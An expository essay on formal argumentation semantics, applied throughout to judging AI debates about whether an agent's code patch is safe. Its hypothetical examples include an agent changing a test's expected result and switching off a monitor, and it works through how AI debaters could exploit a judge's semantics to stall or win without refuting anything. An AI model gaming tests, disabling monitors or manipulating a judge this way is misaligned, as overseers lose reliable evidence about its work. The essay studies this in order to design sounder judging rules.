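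In this example {a, c} is also the only complete, preferred, stable and ideal set. Dung proved that complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics always agree when no chain of attacks can be traced back forever, which in a finite framework means that there are no cycles. If each statement in an AI debate transcript attacks only the one before it, there are no cycles and nothing attacks the last statement, so the last speaker wins under all these semantics. Dung did not draw this conclusion. The choice of semantics matters only when attacks form a cycle, and the most common cycle is a rebuttal, in which two arguments attack each other.

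Suppose Bob adds such a rebuttal:

- **d**: An automatic log records that the agent changed the expected result of a test, so the edit did more than correct a typo.

The diff and the log now contradict each other, and the developer has no reason to trust one more than the other, so *c* and *d* attack each other. Every argument has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded set is empty. There are two preferred sets, {a, c} and {b, d}. In {a, c}, *c* defends itself against *d* by attacking it, and also defends *a* against *b*. In {b, d}, *d* defends itself and *b* against *c*. *c* cannot enter the grounded set by defending itself, because it would have to be accepted first.

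Labels make the difference easier to see. Prakken (2018), in *Argument*, labels an argument "in" exactly when all its attackers are out, and "out" exactly when at least one attacker is in. Arguments that receive neither label are undecided. The example has three labellings that obey these rules:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the diff | in | out | in | out |
| Trust the log | out | in | out | in |
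| Trust neither | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

These are the complete labellings. The grounded labelling is the one with the fewest arguments labelled "in". Preferred labellings are those whose set of "in" arguments cannot be enlarged, and stable labellings are those that leave no argument undecided.

### Rules for a judge

One can read Dung's semantics as rules for a judge who has a complete and accurate graph, though he was not writing about AI judges. A judge who uses grounded semantics accepts only unattacked arguments and the arguments they defend, directly or through other defended arguments. Under preferred semantics, a credulous judge accepts any argument that belongs to at least one preferred set, while a sceptical judge accepts only arguments that belong to all of them.

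When the diff contradicts the log, the credulous judge accepts *a* but also accepts *b*, which attacks *a*. So credulous acceptance shows only that an argument belongs to a position someone could maintain. Prakken thinks the right attitude depends on the task. A court deciding whether a suspect is guilty has to be sceptical, whereas a software agent with two conflicting goals can reasonably pick one and pursue it. A developer who asks whether a patch is safe is closer to the court, because a credulous rule would let Alice win just by producing a record that contradicts Bob's.

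The sceptical judge and the grounded judge agree here, since neither accepts *a*. They disagree when the two sides of an unresolved conflict lead to the same place. Go back to *a* and *b* alone, and suppose Alice has two replies to *b*:

- **e**: One log shows that the agent changed only comments in the tests, so the tests check what they always did.
- **f**: Another log shows that the agent changed only a file that the test program skips, so the edit made no difference.

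The two accounts of the edit are incompatible, so *e* and *f* attack each other, and each attacks *b*. The preferred sets are {a, e} and {a, f}. The sceptical judge accepts *a* because it is in both sets, but accepts neither of the replies that defend it. The grounded judge accepts nothing. Prakken calls an argument in *a*'s position a floating argument, and treats the two verdicts as reflecting different senses in which an argument can be justified, without calling either wrong.

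For a safety decision I would expect the grounded verdict to be the better one, but the reason lies outside the graph.

Both logs may be wrong. If the agent did something that neither log records, *a* loses both its defenders, but the sceptical rule considers only the cases where *e* or *f* is right. The grounded rule avoids this mistake, but under it a single unresolved conflict stops the judge from accepting anything that depends on that conflict.

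Ideal semantics falls between the two. In this example the ideal set is empty, because {a} does not attack *b* and so is not admissible on its own. Suppose instead that *b* is a rebuttal, such as a reviewer's report that the patch is unsafe, and that *e* and *f* are two incompatible reasons to distrust the reviewer. Since *a* and the report contradict each other, *a* attacks the report back. The set {a} is then admissible and contained in both preferred sets, so it is the ideal set, although the grounded set is still empty.

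| Does the judge accept *a*? | Typo reply only | Diff against log | Two incompatible replies to *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | yes | no | no |
| Ideal | yes | no | no |
| Preferred, sceptical | yes | no | yes |
| Preferred, credulous | yes | yes | yes |

A judge who must name a winner cannot return "undecided". The usual remedy is a burden of proof. If Alice loses unless her argument is in, the developer will not install a patch on disputed evidence. But this rule treats "undecided" the same as "out". The developer needs a new argument for safety if *a* is out, but needs to find out whether the diff or the log is accurate if *a* is undecided. In training, Bob would also get the same reward for a stand-off as for a refutation. The 2018 proposal to reward a debater who successfully defends an admission of ignorance helps only if one of the debaters makes that admission.

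### Older theories as special cases

Dung did not think anyone could prove his definitions correct, so he supported them by showing that they reproduce theories researchers had developed for other purposes.

To translate default logic, Dung treats an argument as a pair (K, k), where k is a conclusion and K is the set of justifications that the defaults leading to k rely on. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's justifications. In the patch example, the argument from edited tests relies on the justification "the edit was not just a typo correction". The fact that it was just a typo correction attacks that argument, and nothing attacks this fact because it relies on no justifications. Dung proved that Reiter's extensions correspond exactly to the stable sets of the translated framework.

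Some default theories have no extension because the corresponding argumentation frameworks have no stable set. Preferred sets always exist, so a reasoner who uses them instead can keep unrelated conclusions even when the theory contains the default "if p is consistent, conclude ¬p".

Logic programs, which consist of if-then rules, raise a similar question when a rule contains "not", meaning that the program has failed to establish something. Two standard interpretations of such programs, stable models and the well-founded model, correspond to stable sets and the grounded set respectively. Dung also showed, conversely, that a logic program can evaluate any finite framework using two general rules and a list of attacks. Under these rules, an argument is acceptable if it is not defeated, and it is defeated if an acceptable argument attacks it. An early version of Pollock's theory matches grounded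 semantics whenever each argument has finitely many attackers. In *An abstract, argumentation-theoretic approach to default reasoning*, Bondarenko, Dung and colleagues (1997) later extended the approach to other logics, including some instances of circumscription.

Dung considered games in which players form coalitions and divide the proceeds. Each possible division is an argument. One division attacks another if some coalition can secure its members' shares in the first and every member gets more than in the second. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had defined a solution in the same way as a stable set, as a set of divisions that do not attack each other and that together attack every division outside the set.

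Suppose there are three players. Any two of them can obtain 2 units by cooperating, all three together also get 2, and a player alone gets nothing. One solution consists of the divisions (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). But every division has an attacker, because some pair of players can always do better. To prevent this, each pair would need at least 2 units between them, which requires 3 units in total, and only 2 are available. The grounded set is therefore empty, and a judge who used it would accept no division.

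Von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped to prove that every such game has a solution, but Lucas later constructed a ten-player game without one. Dung took this as evidence that a framework without stable sets can still describe something real, and proposed preferred sets as solutions for such games. He also showed that the stable sets of a suitable framework are the solutions to the stable marriage problem, the problem of pairing men and women so that no two people would both prefer each other to their partners.

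### Does defeating an objection restore the argument?

The definitions are general, as these correspondences show, but they can still give bad answers. Reinstatement is the rule that has drawn the most criticism. In every semantics above, if *b* is the only argument attacking *a* and *c* defeats *b*, then *a* is accepted as firmly as if nobody had raised *b*.

Dung's own example is a dispute between representatives of two countries at war over who is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the other government does not recognise his. The second replies that the first government does not recognise hers either. The first then calls the second government a terrorist government, which, if true, justifies withholding recognition. The countercharge fails and the original complaint stands again. Bodanza and Alessio (2014) accept reinstatement in this dispute, but contrast it with a case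 about Tweety:

- Tweety flies, because it is a bird.
- Tweety does not fly, because it is a penguin.
- Tweety flies, because it is a magic penguin, and magic penguins tend to fly.

The argument about magic penguins defeats the argument about penguins and so reinstates the argument about birds. The conclusion is right, but being a bird now seems a poor reason for it, since Tweety is still a penguin. This criticism goes back to John Horty's *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001), which concerns two systems for representing defeasible arguments, especially legal ones.

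When the rules involve numbers, the same pattern can produce a bad conclusion as well as a bad reason. Suppose birds can normally fly 100 kilometres, penguins cannot fly even 1 kilometre, and magic penguins can fly at least 1 kilometre. If Tweety is a magic penguin, the rule about magic penguins defeats the rule about penguins. Reinstatement then supports the claim that Tweety can fly 100 kilometres, although nothing known about magic penguins supports that figure.

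Prakken replies in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* that Horty's examples do not show that reinstatement is invalid. Some contain patterns that a better formalisation would make explicit, and others depend on hidden assumptions that amount to extra information. In the Tweety example, the missing information is that the rule about birds does not apply to penguins, magic or otherwise. Once added as an undercutter, this information attacks the argument about birds, and the argument about magic penguins does not attack it. The claim about 100 kilometres then fails, while the claim about one kilometre stands.

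The disagreement is about whether defeating an objection also removes the reason for doubting the original argument. It does in the patch example, where the tests are as informative as before if the edit only corrected a typo, but not in Tweety's case. Prakken's reply keeps the semantics simple by having whoever draws the graph represent such differences. In a debate, Bob has to notice the missing undercutter and state it. If he doesn't, a judge who applies the semantics mechanically will restore an argument that a careful listener would still doubt. Psychologists have tested a separate question, which is how far people regain confidence in an argument after it has been defended.

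### Degrees of strength

Gradual semantics replaces the labels with numbers, so a defended argument can recover only part of its strength. A well-known example is the h-categoriser, which *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2016) credits to Besnard and Hunter. The strength of an argument is

s(a) = 1 / (1 + the sum of the strengths of a's attackers)

In the patch example, *c* has no attackers, so its strength is 1. Then *b* has strength 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and *a* has strength 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. The reply about the typo raises *a* from 1/2 to 2/3 but does not bring it back to 1.

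The h-categoriser differs more sharply from Dung's semantics in longer exchanges. If each new statement attacks the one before, the h-categoriser gives the opening argument a strength of 1, then 1/2, 2/3, 3/5, 5/8 and so on. The strength settles near 0.618, so the last statement in a long exchange hardly changes it. Under Dung's semantics, every new statement switches the opening argument between in and out. When the diff and the log contradict each other, the h-categoriser gives all four arguments a strength of about 0.618, which fits their shared label of "undecided".

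The formula has exactly one solution for every finite framework, even one with cycles. But *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) points out that its scores do not necessarily match classical acceptance well. Suppose an argument faces three objections, and an unattacked reply defeats each of them. Each objection has strength 1/2, so the argument has strength 1/(1 + 3/2) = 0.4. An argument with one unanswered objection has strength 0.5. Dung's semantics accepts the argument with strength 0.4 and rejects the one with strength 0.5, so no cut-off on the scores can reproduce its results. A judge who scored debates this way would give Bob a reason to raise many bad objections, since each one lowers Alice's score even after she has refuted it.

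Part of the trouble is that every argument starts with the same strength. *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* (2022) gives a weighted version that replaces the 1 on top of the fraction with a starting weight w(a). If the judge gives a weak objection a weight of 0.2 and nobody replies to it, the argument it attacks, with a weight of 1, keeps a strength of 1/1.2, or about 0.83. But a persuasive debater may influence the weights the judge chooses.

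QuAD, short for quantitative argumentation debate, also counts arguments in favour. Baroni, Romano and colleagues developed it in *Automatic evaluation of design alternatives with quantitative argumentation* for engineers comparing designs, who need to know how strong the case for each option is. Each argument has a base score θ between 0 and 1. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, who use QuAD as a yardstick for AI judges, state the calculation as follows:

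- With attackers only, multiply θ by (1 − strength) for each attacker.
- With supporters only, multiply 1 − θ by (1 − strength) for each supporter, and subtract the result from 1.
- With both, take the average of the two results.

In the patch example, base scores of 0.5 give final scores of 0.5 for *c*, 0.25 for *b* and 0.375 for *a*. If every base score is 1 and there are only attacks, the formula gives 1 to the arguments that Dung's semantics accepts and 0 to the rest. The formula applies only to graphs without cycles, so it cannot directly represent two records that contradict each other.

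The averaging step also has a flaw that a debater could exploit. An argument with a base score of 0.5 and an attacker of strength 1 scores 0. Adding a very weak supporter, of strength 0.01, raises the score to about 0.25, because the 0 is now averaged with a second result of 0.505. A later variant, DF-QuAD (for "discontinuity-free"), removes such jumps.

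## Can an argument that defeats itself still block a sound one?

Reinstatement can restore an argument too easily, but Dung's semantics can also fail to accept an argument whose only attacker no one could accept. Dung noted this problem at the end of his 1995 paper and left it open. In *Revisiting the Foundations of Abstract Argumentation* (2020), Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht proposed one of several solutions, each of which involves a tradeoff.

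### The smallest case

Suppose the developer knows that the tests pass only because Alice, an AI system, reported it. Her argument *a* is that the patch is therefore safe. Bob, another AI system, replies:

- **x**: AI systems in this debate are unreliable, so their statements support nothing.

If this is a good objection to *a*, it is an equally good objection to *x*, because Bob is also an AI system in this debate. So *x* attacks both *a* and itself, and R = {(x, x), (x, a)}. No conflict-free set can contain *x*, yet *a* fares no better:

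- **Grounded:** F(∅) = ∅, because both arguments have an attacker.
- **Preferred:** The set {a} is not admissible, because nothing in it attacks *x*. Only the empty set is admissible.
- **Stable:** There is no stable set. Both ∅ and {a} leave *x* outside without attacking it, and any set containing *x* conflicts with itself.

The labels give the same result. If *x* is in, its attacker must be out, and if *x* is out, an attacker must be in. The only attacker of *x* is *x* itself, so neither label is possible. Therefore *x* is undecided, and so is *a*.

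AI systems may well be unreliable, but to doubt *a* for that reason, the developer would need grounds that do not come from Bob. An argument from such grounds would not attack itself, and it would defeat *a* in the ordinary way.

### Loops of three

An argument can also defeat itself indirectly. Suppose three programs monitor the agent's work, and Bob cites all of them:

- **p**: The first monitor reports that the second is broken.
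- **q**: The second monitor reports that the third is broken.
- **r**: The third monitor reports that the first monitor and the test program are both broken.

Here *p* attacks *q*, *q* attacks *r*, and *r* attacks both *p* and *a*. If *p* is in, then *q* is out, so *r* is in and *p* must be out. If *p* is out, then *r* is in, so *q* is out and *p* must be in. Either assumption leads to a contradiction, so all three arguments are undecided, and so is *a*. The same happens in any isolated loop with an odd number of arguments. In an even loop, the labels can alternate between in and out, which is why two arguments that rebut each other produce two preferred sets.

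However, an argument from outside can break an odd loop. If an engineer inspects the second monitor and finds that it is broken, the engineer's report defeats *q*, and *r* stands. A judge should then reject *a*. So a repair cannot simply delete every argument in an odd loop.

These loops are also why stable sets can fail to exist. As with the default "if p is consistent, conclude ¬p", a loop can affect conclusions on unrelated subjects. Suppose someone adds an argument to the original patch example that is about another subject and attacks only itself. Then {a, c} is no longer stable, and no other set is either. A sceptical judge would again have to accept everything, including the self-attacking argument. If the judge instead required at least one stable set to exist, one such argument anywhere in the record would prevent the judge from accepting anything.

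### Semi-stable sets

Semi-stable semantics removes this problem. *Revisiting initial sets in abstract argumentation* (Thimm, 2022) defines a semi-stable set as an admissible set S for which S together with everything it attacks is as large as possible, which leaves as little undecided as possible. Every finite framework has a semi-stable set, and if there are stable sets, the semi-stable sets are exactly those. With the unrelated self-attacker added, {a, c} is semi-stable, so the developer can still accept the patch.

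But semi-stable sets have to be admissible, so they cannot contain *a* when *x* attacks it. They also introduce a new weakness. Return to the dispute between the diff (*c*) and the log (*d*), which attack each other. Suppose the third monitor now reports only on the first, and the log also shows that the agent switched the first monitor off, so *d* attacks *p*. There are two preferred sets:

- {c}, which leaves *p*, *q* and *r* undecided.
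- {d, q}, in which *d* defeats *p*, so *q* stands and defeats *r*.

*Weakly Complete Semantics Based on Undecidedness Blocking* (Dondio and Longo, 2021) works out the preferred sets of a graph with this shape. Only {d, q} leaves no argument undecided, so it is the only stable set and the only semi-stable one. The judge would therefore trust the log over the diff just because the log resolves a puzzle about monitors. If *a* and *b* are added back, *b* is accepted and *a* is rejected.

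This violates directionality, the principle that the verdict on an argument must depend only on arguments with a chain of attacks leading to it. No such chain runs from the monitors to the diff or the log. Grounded and preferred semantics both satisfy directionality.

### Judging one component at a time

CF2 semantics gives up admissibility. It divides the graph into strongly connected components, where two arguments belong to the same component if chains of attacks lead from each to the other. An argument that is in no loop forms its own component. CF2 goes through the components in order, attackers first. In each one, it discards the arguments that accepted arguments from earlier components attack, then picks a maximal conflict-free set from the rest. If the discarding splits the component into smaller ones, CF2 applies the same procedure to those instead.

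In the smallest case, {x} is the first component. Its only conflict-free subset is empty, so nothing accepted attacks *a*, and CF2 accepts *a*. The components must be evaluated in order. If the judge could pick any maximal conflict-free set from the whole graph, the judge could accept *a* even against an unanswered objection that has nothing wrong with it, since {a} is conflict-free and cannot be enlarged. Baumann and colleagues reject that simpler rule for this reason.

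When the three monitors attack *a*, CF2 gives the sets {a, p}, {a, q} and {r}. A credulous judge accepts *a* and a sceptical judge does not. But each of these sets is hard to justify. For example, {a, p} contains no attacker of *r*, which attacks *p*. The set also defends *r*, because *p* defeats *q*, the only attacker of *r*, yet it cannot include *r*. CF2 therefore violates reinstatement, as Dauphin, Rienstra and van der Torre note in *A Principle-Based Analysis of Weakly Admissible Semantics*. It does satisfy directionality.

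### Defence against serious attackers only

Baumann and colleagues argue that a set of arguments need only defend itself against attackers that have some chance of being accepted. To identify these attackers, they use the reduct. The reduct of a framework F by a set E, written Fᴱ, is what remains after deleting E and everything that E attacks. It contains the arguments that are still open if someone accepts E.

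A set E is weakly admissible in F if it meets two conditions:

1. E is conflict-free.
2. No attacker of E belongs to any weakly admissible set of Fᴱ.

The recursion in the definition ends because the reduct by a non-empty set has fewer arguments than F. The empty set is always weakly admissible because it has no attackers. Ordinary admissibility has a stricter second condition, which allows no attacker of E to remain in Fᴱ.

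In the smallest case, the test of {a} takes three steps.

1. Since *a* attacks nothing, the reduct by {a} contains *x* and its attack on itself.
2. The set {x} is not conflict-free, so the only weakly admissible set of the reduct is empty.
3. The attacker *x* therefore belongs to no weakly admissible set, and {a} is weakly admissible.

With the three monitors, the test needs another level.

1. The reduct by {a} contains the loop of *p*, *q* and *r*. The question is whether *r*, which attacks *a*, belongs to a weakly admissible set there.
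2. Any two arguments in the loop conflict, so the only candidate is {r}.
3. The reduct of the loop by {r} removes *r* and *p* and leaves *q* with no attacker. So {q} is weakly admissible there.
4. Since *q* attacks *r*, {r} fails the test, and {a} passes.

Adding the engineer's report against *q* creates an admissible set containing the report and *r*. Every admissible set is also weakly admissible, so *r* is now a serious attacker and {a} is no longer weakly admissible. The definition therefore gives the right result whether the loop is intact or broken. It also rejects an argument with an ordinary unanswered objection, unlike the simpler rule of picking any maximal conflict-free set.

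Baumann and colleagues proved that deleting all self-attacking arguments from a framework never changes its weakly admissible sets. This result depends on treating arguments as nodes with no internal structure. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) extends the semantics to a system in which assumptions can support other assumptions. In that system, a self-attacking assumption does not affect the assumptions it attacks, but it still counts against those that support it.

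### An attacker that does not defeat itself

The definition also dismisses some attackers that are not self-defeating. In *Comparing Weak Admissibility Semantics to their Dung-style Counterparts*, Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht (2020) give an example that they call surprising at first glance. In it, *b* attacks *a*, while *e* and *f* attack each other and both attack *b*. Alice's two incompatible replies to the point about the edited tests have the same structure.

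The set {a} is weakly admissible without either reply. In the reduct by {a}, the only candidate containing *b* is {b}. Its own reduct consists of *e* and *f*, and {e} is weakly admissible there and attacks *b*. So *b* belongs to no weakly admissible set, and *a* needs no defence against it. Although *b* is a coherent objection, the definition excludes it because one reply or the other would defeat it, without settling which.

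This also affects cautious judges. A set E weakly defends further arguments if they all belong to one weakly admissible set of Fᴱ and none of their attackers belongs to any such set. Baumann and colleagues call a weakly admissible set weakly complete if it contains everything it weakly defends. A weakly complete set is weakly grounded if no smaller set is weakly complete. In the example, the weakly grounded set is {a}, while Dung's grounded set is empty. They proved that in any framework without odd loops, the weakly grounded set contains exactly the arguments that belong to every preferred set. A judge who switched to weakly grounded semantics to deal with *x* would therefore accept *a* here as well, even though both logs may be wrong.

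Weakly complete sets also violate directionality. Dauphin and colleagues considered a graph like the one in which the log defeats the first monitor. The diff and the log on their own have the weakly complete sets ∅, {c} and {d}, but adding the monitors leaves only {c} and {d, q}. The judge can then no longer suspend judgement between the diff and the log, and there are two weakly grounded sets instead of one. Weakly preferred sets, the largest weakly admissible ones, do satisfy directionality, according to *Non-Admissibility in Abstract Argumentation* (Dvořák, Rienstra and colleagues, 2022). The recursion also makes it computationally hard to decide whether a set is weakly admissible. Dvořák, Ulbricht and Woltran proved in *Recursion in Abstract Argumentation is Hard* (2022) that this problem is PSPACE-complete.

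### Letting unresolved attacks lapse

Dondio and Longo instead change how arguments are labelled. They keep the rule that an argument is out exactly when some attacker is in, but allow an argument to be in when some of its attackers are undecided. In the smallest case, this adds a second labelling, in which *x* is undecided and *a* is in. They call their semantics weakly complete, a name Baumann and colleagues also use for a different semantics.

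This approach applies the ambiguity blocking of defeasible logic to whole arguments. A stricter version, undecidedness-blocking grounded semantics, always ignores attacks from undecided arguments in earlier components and gives exactly one labelling.

With the incompatible replies, *e* and *f* are undecided, so their attacks on *b* have no effect, and *b* is in and *a* is out. Three cautious semantics therefore give different results on the same graph. Dung's grounded semantics leaves *a* undecided, weakly grounded semantics accepts it, and undecidedness-blocking grounded semantics rejects it. The last two differ in how they interpret a conflict between two pieces of evidence. Baumann and colleagues hold that either piece would be enough to defeat *b*, while Dondio and Longo consider neither reliable enough to do so.

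Researchers cannot settle such disagreements by examples alone, so they also compare semantics by general principles. One principle, abstention, requires that if an argument is in under one labelling and out under another, some labelling leaves it undecided.

| Semantics | Accepts *a* against *x* | Reinstatement | Directionality | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | no | yes | yes | no |
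| Semi-stable | no | yes | no | no |
| CF2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Weakly complete (Baumann and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Weakly preferred (Baumann and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Weakly complete (Dondio and Longo) | in one of two labellings | yes | yes | yes |
| Undecidedness-blocking grounded | yes | yes | yes | yes |

By this count, as Dondio and Longo themselves argue, their semantics do best. But the principles do not measure how easily someone could exploit a semantics. When the diff and the log contradict each other, the diff's attack on *b* has no effect under undecidedness-blocking grounded semantics, so *b* is in and *a* is out. Bob can therefore defeat *a* by matching Alice's reply without refuting it.

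### Stalling in a debate

These papers do not discuss AI debate, so I infer the connection from their definitions. If the judge uses grounded semantics and Alice bears the burden of proof, Bob wins whether her argument *a* is undecided or out, so he can win with *x* even when he has no good objection. Shifting the burden to Bob gives Alice the same opportunity. If she wins unless *a* is out, she can direct a self-defeating argument at Bob's sound objection *b*. That leaves *b* undecided, and therefore *a* too, so she wins.

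Scoring a stand-off as a draw reduces the gain from stalling but does not remove it. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and Bob is losing. When Alice bears the burden of proof, a stand-off counts as a win for Bob, so stalling raises his score from −1 to 1. When a stand-off counts as a draw, stalling still raises his score from −1 to 0.

A better rule would be that debaters may not attack their own arguments. If two statements by the same debater conflict, the debater has to withdraw one. This rules out *x* and every longer odd loop, including those with statements from both sides. Every attack would go from one debater to the other, so any loop of attacks would alternate between Alice and Bob and could only return to its start after an even number of steps.

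The rule also guarantees a stable set. Once the judge accepts the grounded set and discards everything it attacks, each remaining argument must have a remaining attacker, since otherwise the grounded set would defend it and already include it. That attacker belongs to the other side, so Alice's remaining arguments together attack all of Bob's, and Bob's together attack all of hers. Adding either group to the grounded set gives a stable set, and the judge has a straightforward choice between two accounts. The rule would also stop Bob from helping the log by attaching the puzzle about monitors to it.

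Alice could no longer offer both *e* and *f*, since they contradict each other. She could instead offer a single argument that the edit did not change what the tests check, whichever log is right. That argument has the explicit premise that one of the logs is right, and Bob can attack that premise. The judge would no longer have to choose between a semantics that makes this assumption implicitly and one that does not.

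Someone still has to notice that a debater's statements conflict. If Alice points out the conflict, her remark is an unattacked argument against *x*, so ordinary grounded semantics accepts the remark and then *a*, without weak admissibility. But she needs a turn to do this, so Bob must not be allowed to introduce *x* in the final speech. The rule also doesn't prevent Bob from stalling with a single piece of false evidence that contradicts Alice's. In the graph, this looks the same as an honest disagreement, and the judge can tell them apart only by checking the evidence.

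## Can accepted arguments yield unacceptable conclusions?

In Dung's theory, arguments accepted together never attack each other, but their conclusions can still be jointly inconsistent. The graph contains only the attacks someone has drawn, so it may omit some. Identifying the attacks it needs requires examining the premises, rules and conclusions inside each argument.

### Arguments built from rules

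ASPIC+, which grew out of a European research project, is a framework for building Dung's graphs from rules. In Prakken's textbook version, the user supplies three things:

- strict and defeasible rules, written → and ⇒ as in Nute's defeasible logic
- premises, divided into axioms, which nobody may attack, and ordinary premises, which anyone may attack
- a preference ordering, which ranks some arguments above others

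An argument starts from premises and applies rules one after another. The part of an argument up to each step is itself an argument, called a subargument, and an attack on a subargument is also an attack on everything built on it. Opponents may undermine only ordinary premises, and may rebut or undercut only defeasible steps. They cannot attack the conclusion of a strict rule directly, so to reject it they must reject something it was derived from.

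A successful attack is called a defeat. Undercutting always succeeds, but rebuttal and undermining fail if the attacked subargument is strictly preferred to the attacker. Dung's semantics then apply to the graph of defeats.

The preference ordering over arguments can decide which conclusion is accepted. Suppose a professor snores in a library, and three rules apply, from strongest to weakest: the library may deny access to people who misbehave, it may not deny access to professors, and snoring is misbehaviour. The last-link principle compares only the last defeasible rule in each argument, so the library may deny access. The weakest-link principle compares the weakest rule in each argument, so the library may not deny access, because the argument for doing so relies on the rule about snoring. Prakken reports that some researchers favour last link for legal rules. He finds weakest link more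 plausible for factual questions, because doubt about an early step carries over to the conclusion. By that reasoning, weakest link is the better choice for deciding whether a patch is safe.

Assumption-based argumentation, developed by Bondarenko, Dung and colleagues, is simpler. All its rules are strict, and anything uncertain becomes an explicit assumption. Each assumption has a contrary, and an argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of one of its assumptions. "Passing tests normally mean a safe patch" becomes a strict rule with two assumptions: that the rule applies here, and that nothing shows the patch to be unsafe. An undercutter attacks the first assumption and a rebuttal attacks the second. Prakken reports that Dung and Thang proved that this translation preserves the conclusions of a simple version of ASPIC+ without preferences, but that nobody knows whether the translation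 can be extended to the whole framework.

### Married and a bachelor

Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, showed that several published systems accepted conclusions that no one could believe together. Their main example is about a man called John, who wears what looks like a wedding ring and often stays out late with his friends. There are four rules:

- wears a ring ⇒ married
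- stays out late ⇒ bachelor
- married → has a wife
- bachelor → has no wife

The original ASPIC system let an argument attack any conclusion that depended on a defeasible rule, even if the last step was strict. The arguments for "has a wife" and "has no wife" therefore attack each other, and the grounded set contains neither. But nothing attacks the arguments for "married" or "bachelor", so the system accepts both. Nute's defeasible logic gives the same result. ASPIC+ bans attacks on the conclusions of strict rules, so under it these four rules produce no attacks, and the system accepts that John both has and does not have a wife.

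Caminada and Amgoud proposed three requirements called rationality postulates. Let S be the conclusions of an accepted set of arguments, and let Cl(S) be S together with everything that can be derived from S by the strict rules.

- Closure: Cl(S) = S, so the system accepts whatever strictly follows from what it accepts.
- Direct consistency: S never contains both a statement and its negation.
- Indirect consistency: Cl(S) never contains both a statement and its negation.

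Closure and direct consistency together guarantee indirect consistency. In the original system, John's case satisfies direct consistency but violates the other two postulates. A user who applied the strict rules to the system's output would reach a contradiction in two steps.

Earlier researchers had tried to catch such conflicts by widening the definition of attack. Prakken and Giovanni Sartor extended each argument with strict rules before comparing it with others. This handles John's case but misses two conclusions that contradict a known fact only when combined. Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari checked whether two conclusions together led to a contradiction. Caminada and Amgoud then gave an example in which it takes four conclusions to produce a contradiction, so comparing final conclusions two at a time misses it.

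### Transposed rules

Their solution was to add strict rules that the existing ones already imply. A transposed version of a strict rule swaps one of its premises with its conclusion and negates both. For a rule with several premises,

φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ

the i-th transposed version keeps all the premises except φᵢ, adds ¬ψ, and concludes ¬φᵢ. A rule with n premises has n transposed versions, so the additions are cheap.

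In John's case, the new rules are "has no wife → not married" and "has a wife → not a bachelor". We can now argue that John is married, so he has a wife, so he is not a bachelor. This argument attacks the argument that he is a bachelor, and a matching argument attacks the claim that he is married. The grounded set contains only the facts about the ring and the late nights. The two preferred sets are one in which John is married with a wife and one in which he is a bachelor without one. Each set is closed and consistent.

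*Rationality Postulates* (Caminada 2017) sketches why this works in general. Suppose an accepted set contained an argument A for c and an argument B for ¬c. At least one of them, say A, uses a defeasible rule. Only strict rules lie between the last defeasible step in A and c, so the transposed rules can be applied backwards from ¬c to build an argument D against that step. Since the set is admissible, it must contain an argument that defeats D. But every defeasible step in D comes from A or B, so whatever defeats D also defeats A or B. The set would then conflict with itself, which an admissible set cannot do.

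This proof depends on the ban on attacking strict conclusions. Caminada gives the example of John, Mary and Suzy, who each want to ride a two-seat tandem. If John and Mary ride, Suzy cannot. Without the ban, the argument "Suzy wants to ride, so she will" could attack the argument that she cannot ride because John and Mary do. The three arguments from what each person wants would then defend one another, and one preferred set would contain all three, so that all three ride. With the ban, each preferred set contains only two of them.

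Preferences add further conditions. Suppose the only strict rule is "married → not a bachelor", and the rule about the ring is weaker than the rule about late nights. The argument from the ring to "not a bachelor" is too weak to defeat "bachelor", and nothing attacks "married", so John is again both married and a bachelor. If we add the transposed rule, "bachelor → not married", the stronger argument from late nights defeats the claim that he is married. Prakken and Sanjay Modgil proved that ASPIC+ satisfies the postulates under grounded, preferred and stable semantics if the strict rules include their transposed versions, the axioms are consistent, and the preference ordering is "reasonable". In a reasonable ordering, arguments with nothing uncertain in them rank above all others, only uncertain premises and defeasible rules affect an argument's strength, and there are no cycles. The last-link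 and weakest-link orderings both meet these conditions.

The ban on attacking strict conclusions rules out some direct objections in conversation. Suppose someone says that a colleague will attend two conferences because both accepted his papers, and Mary replies that his budget of £1,000 covers only one trip. Mary may not attack "He will attend both" because it is a strict conclusion. She has to argue that he will miss one particular conference because he is going to the other, and she has no evidence for either version. Caminada considers this unnatural. But lifting the ban preserves the postulates only under grounded semantics, and only if the rules have no priorities or a complete ranking.

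Like Mary, a debater who finds a contradiction in an opponent's case often knows that one of several claims is false but not which one. In Jesse Heyninck and Christian Straßer's system, an argument of the form "one of these is false" can attack all the claims together. Caminada describes their system as the first he knows of that combines classical logic, defeasible rules and preferences while satisfying all the postulates.

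### Contamination

Many researchers want the strict rules to include all of classical logic, in which a contradiction implies every statement. A dispute about one subject can then block conclusions about another. For example, John says a cup of coffee contains sugar, Mary says it does not, and a forecaster predicts rain. In classical logic, the two statements about sugar combine into an argument that it will not rain, which attacks the forecast. Under grounded semantics, neither statement about sugar can defeat the combined argument, so the system no longer accepts the forecast.

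Deleting the rule that derives anything from a contradiction does not help, because two ordinary logical steps can still produce the same result. "The coffee contains sugar" implies "the coffee contains sugar or it will not rain", and adding "the coffee contains no sugar" gives "it will not rain".

Preferred semantics solves this version because each preferred set contains one of the two claims about the sugar, which defeats the combined argument. The problem returns if John and Mary each also call themselves unreliable. Each admission undercuts both itself and the speaker's claim about the sugar. No admissible set can then contain either claim, and nothing in an admissible set defeats the argument against rain. The forecast therefore fails under every semantics based on admissible sets.

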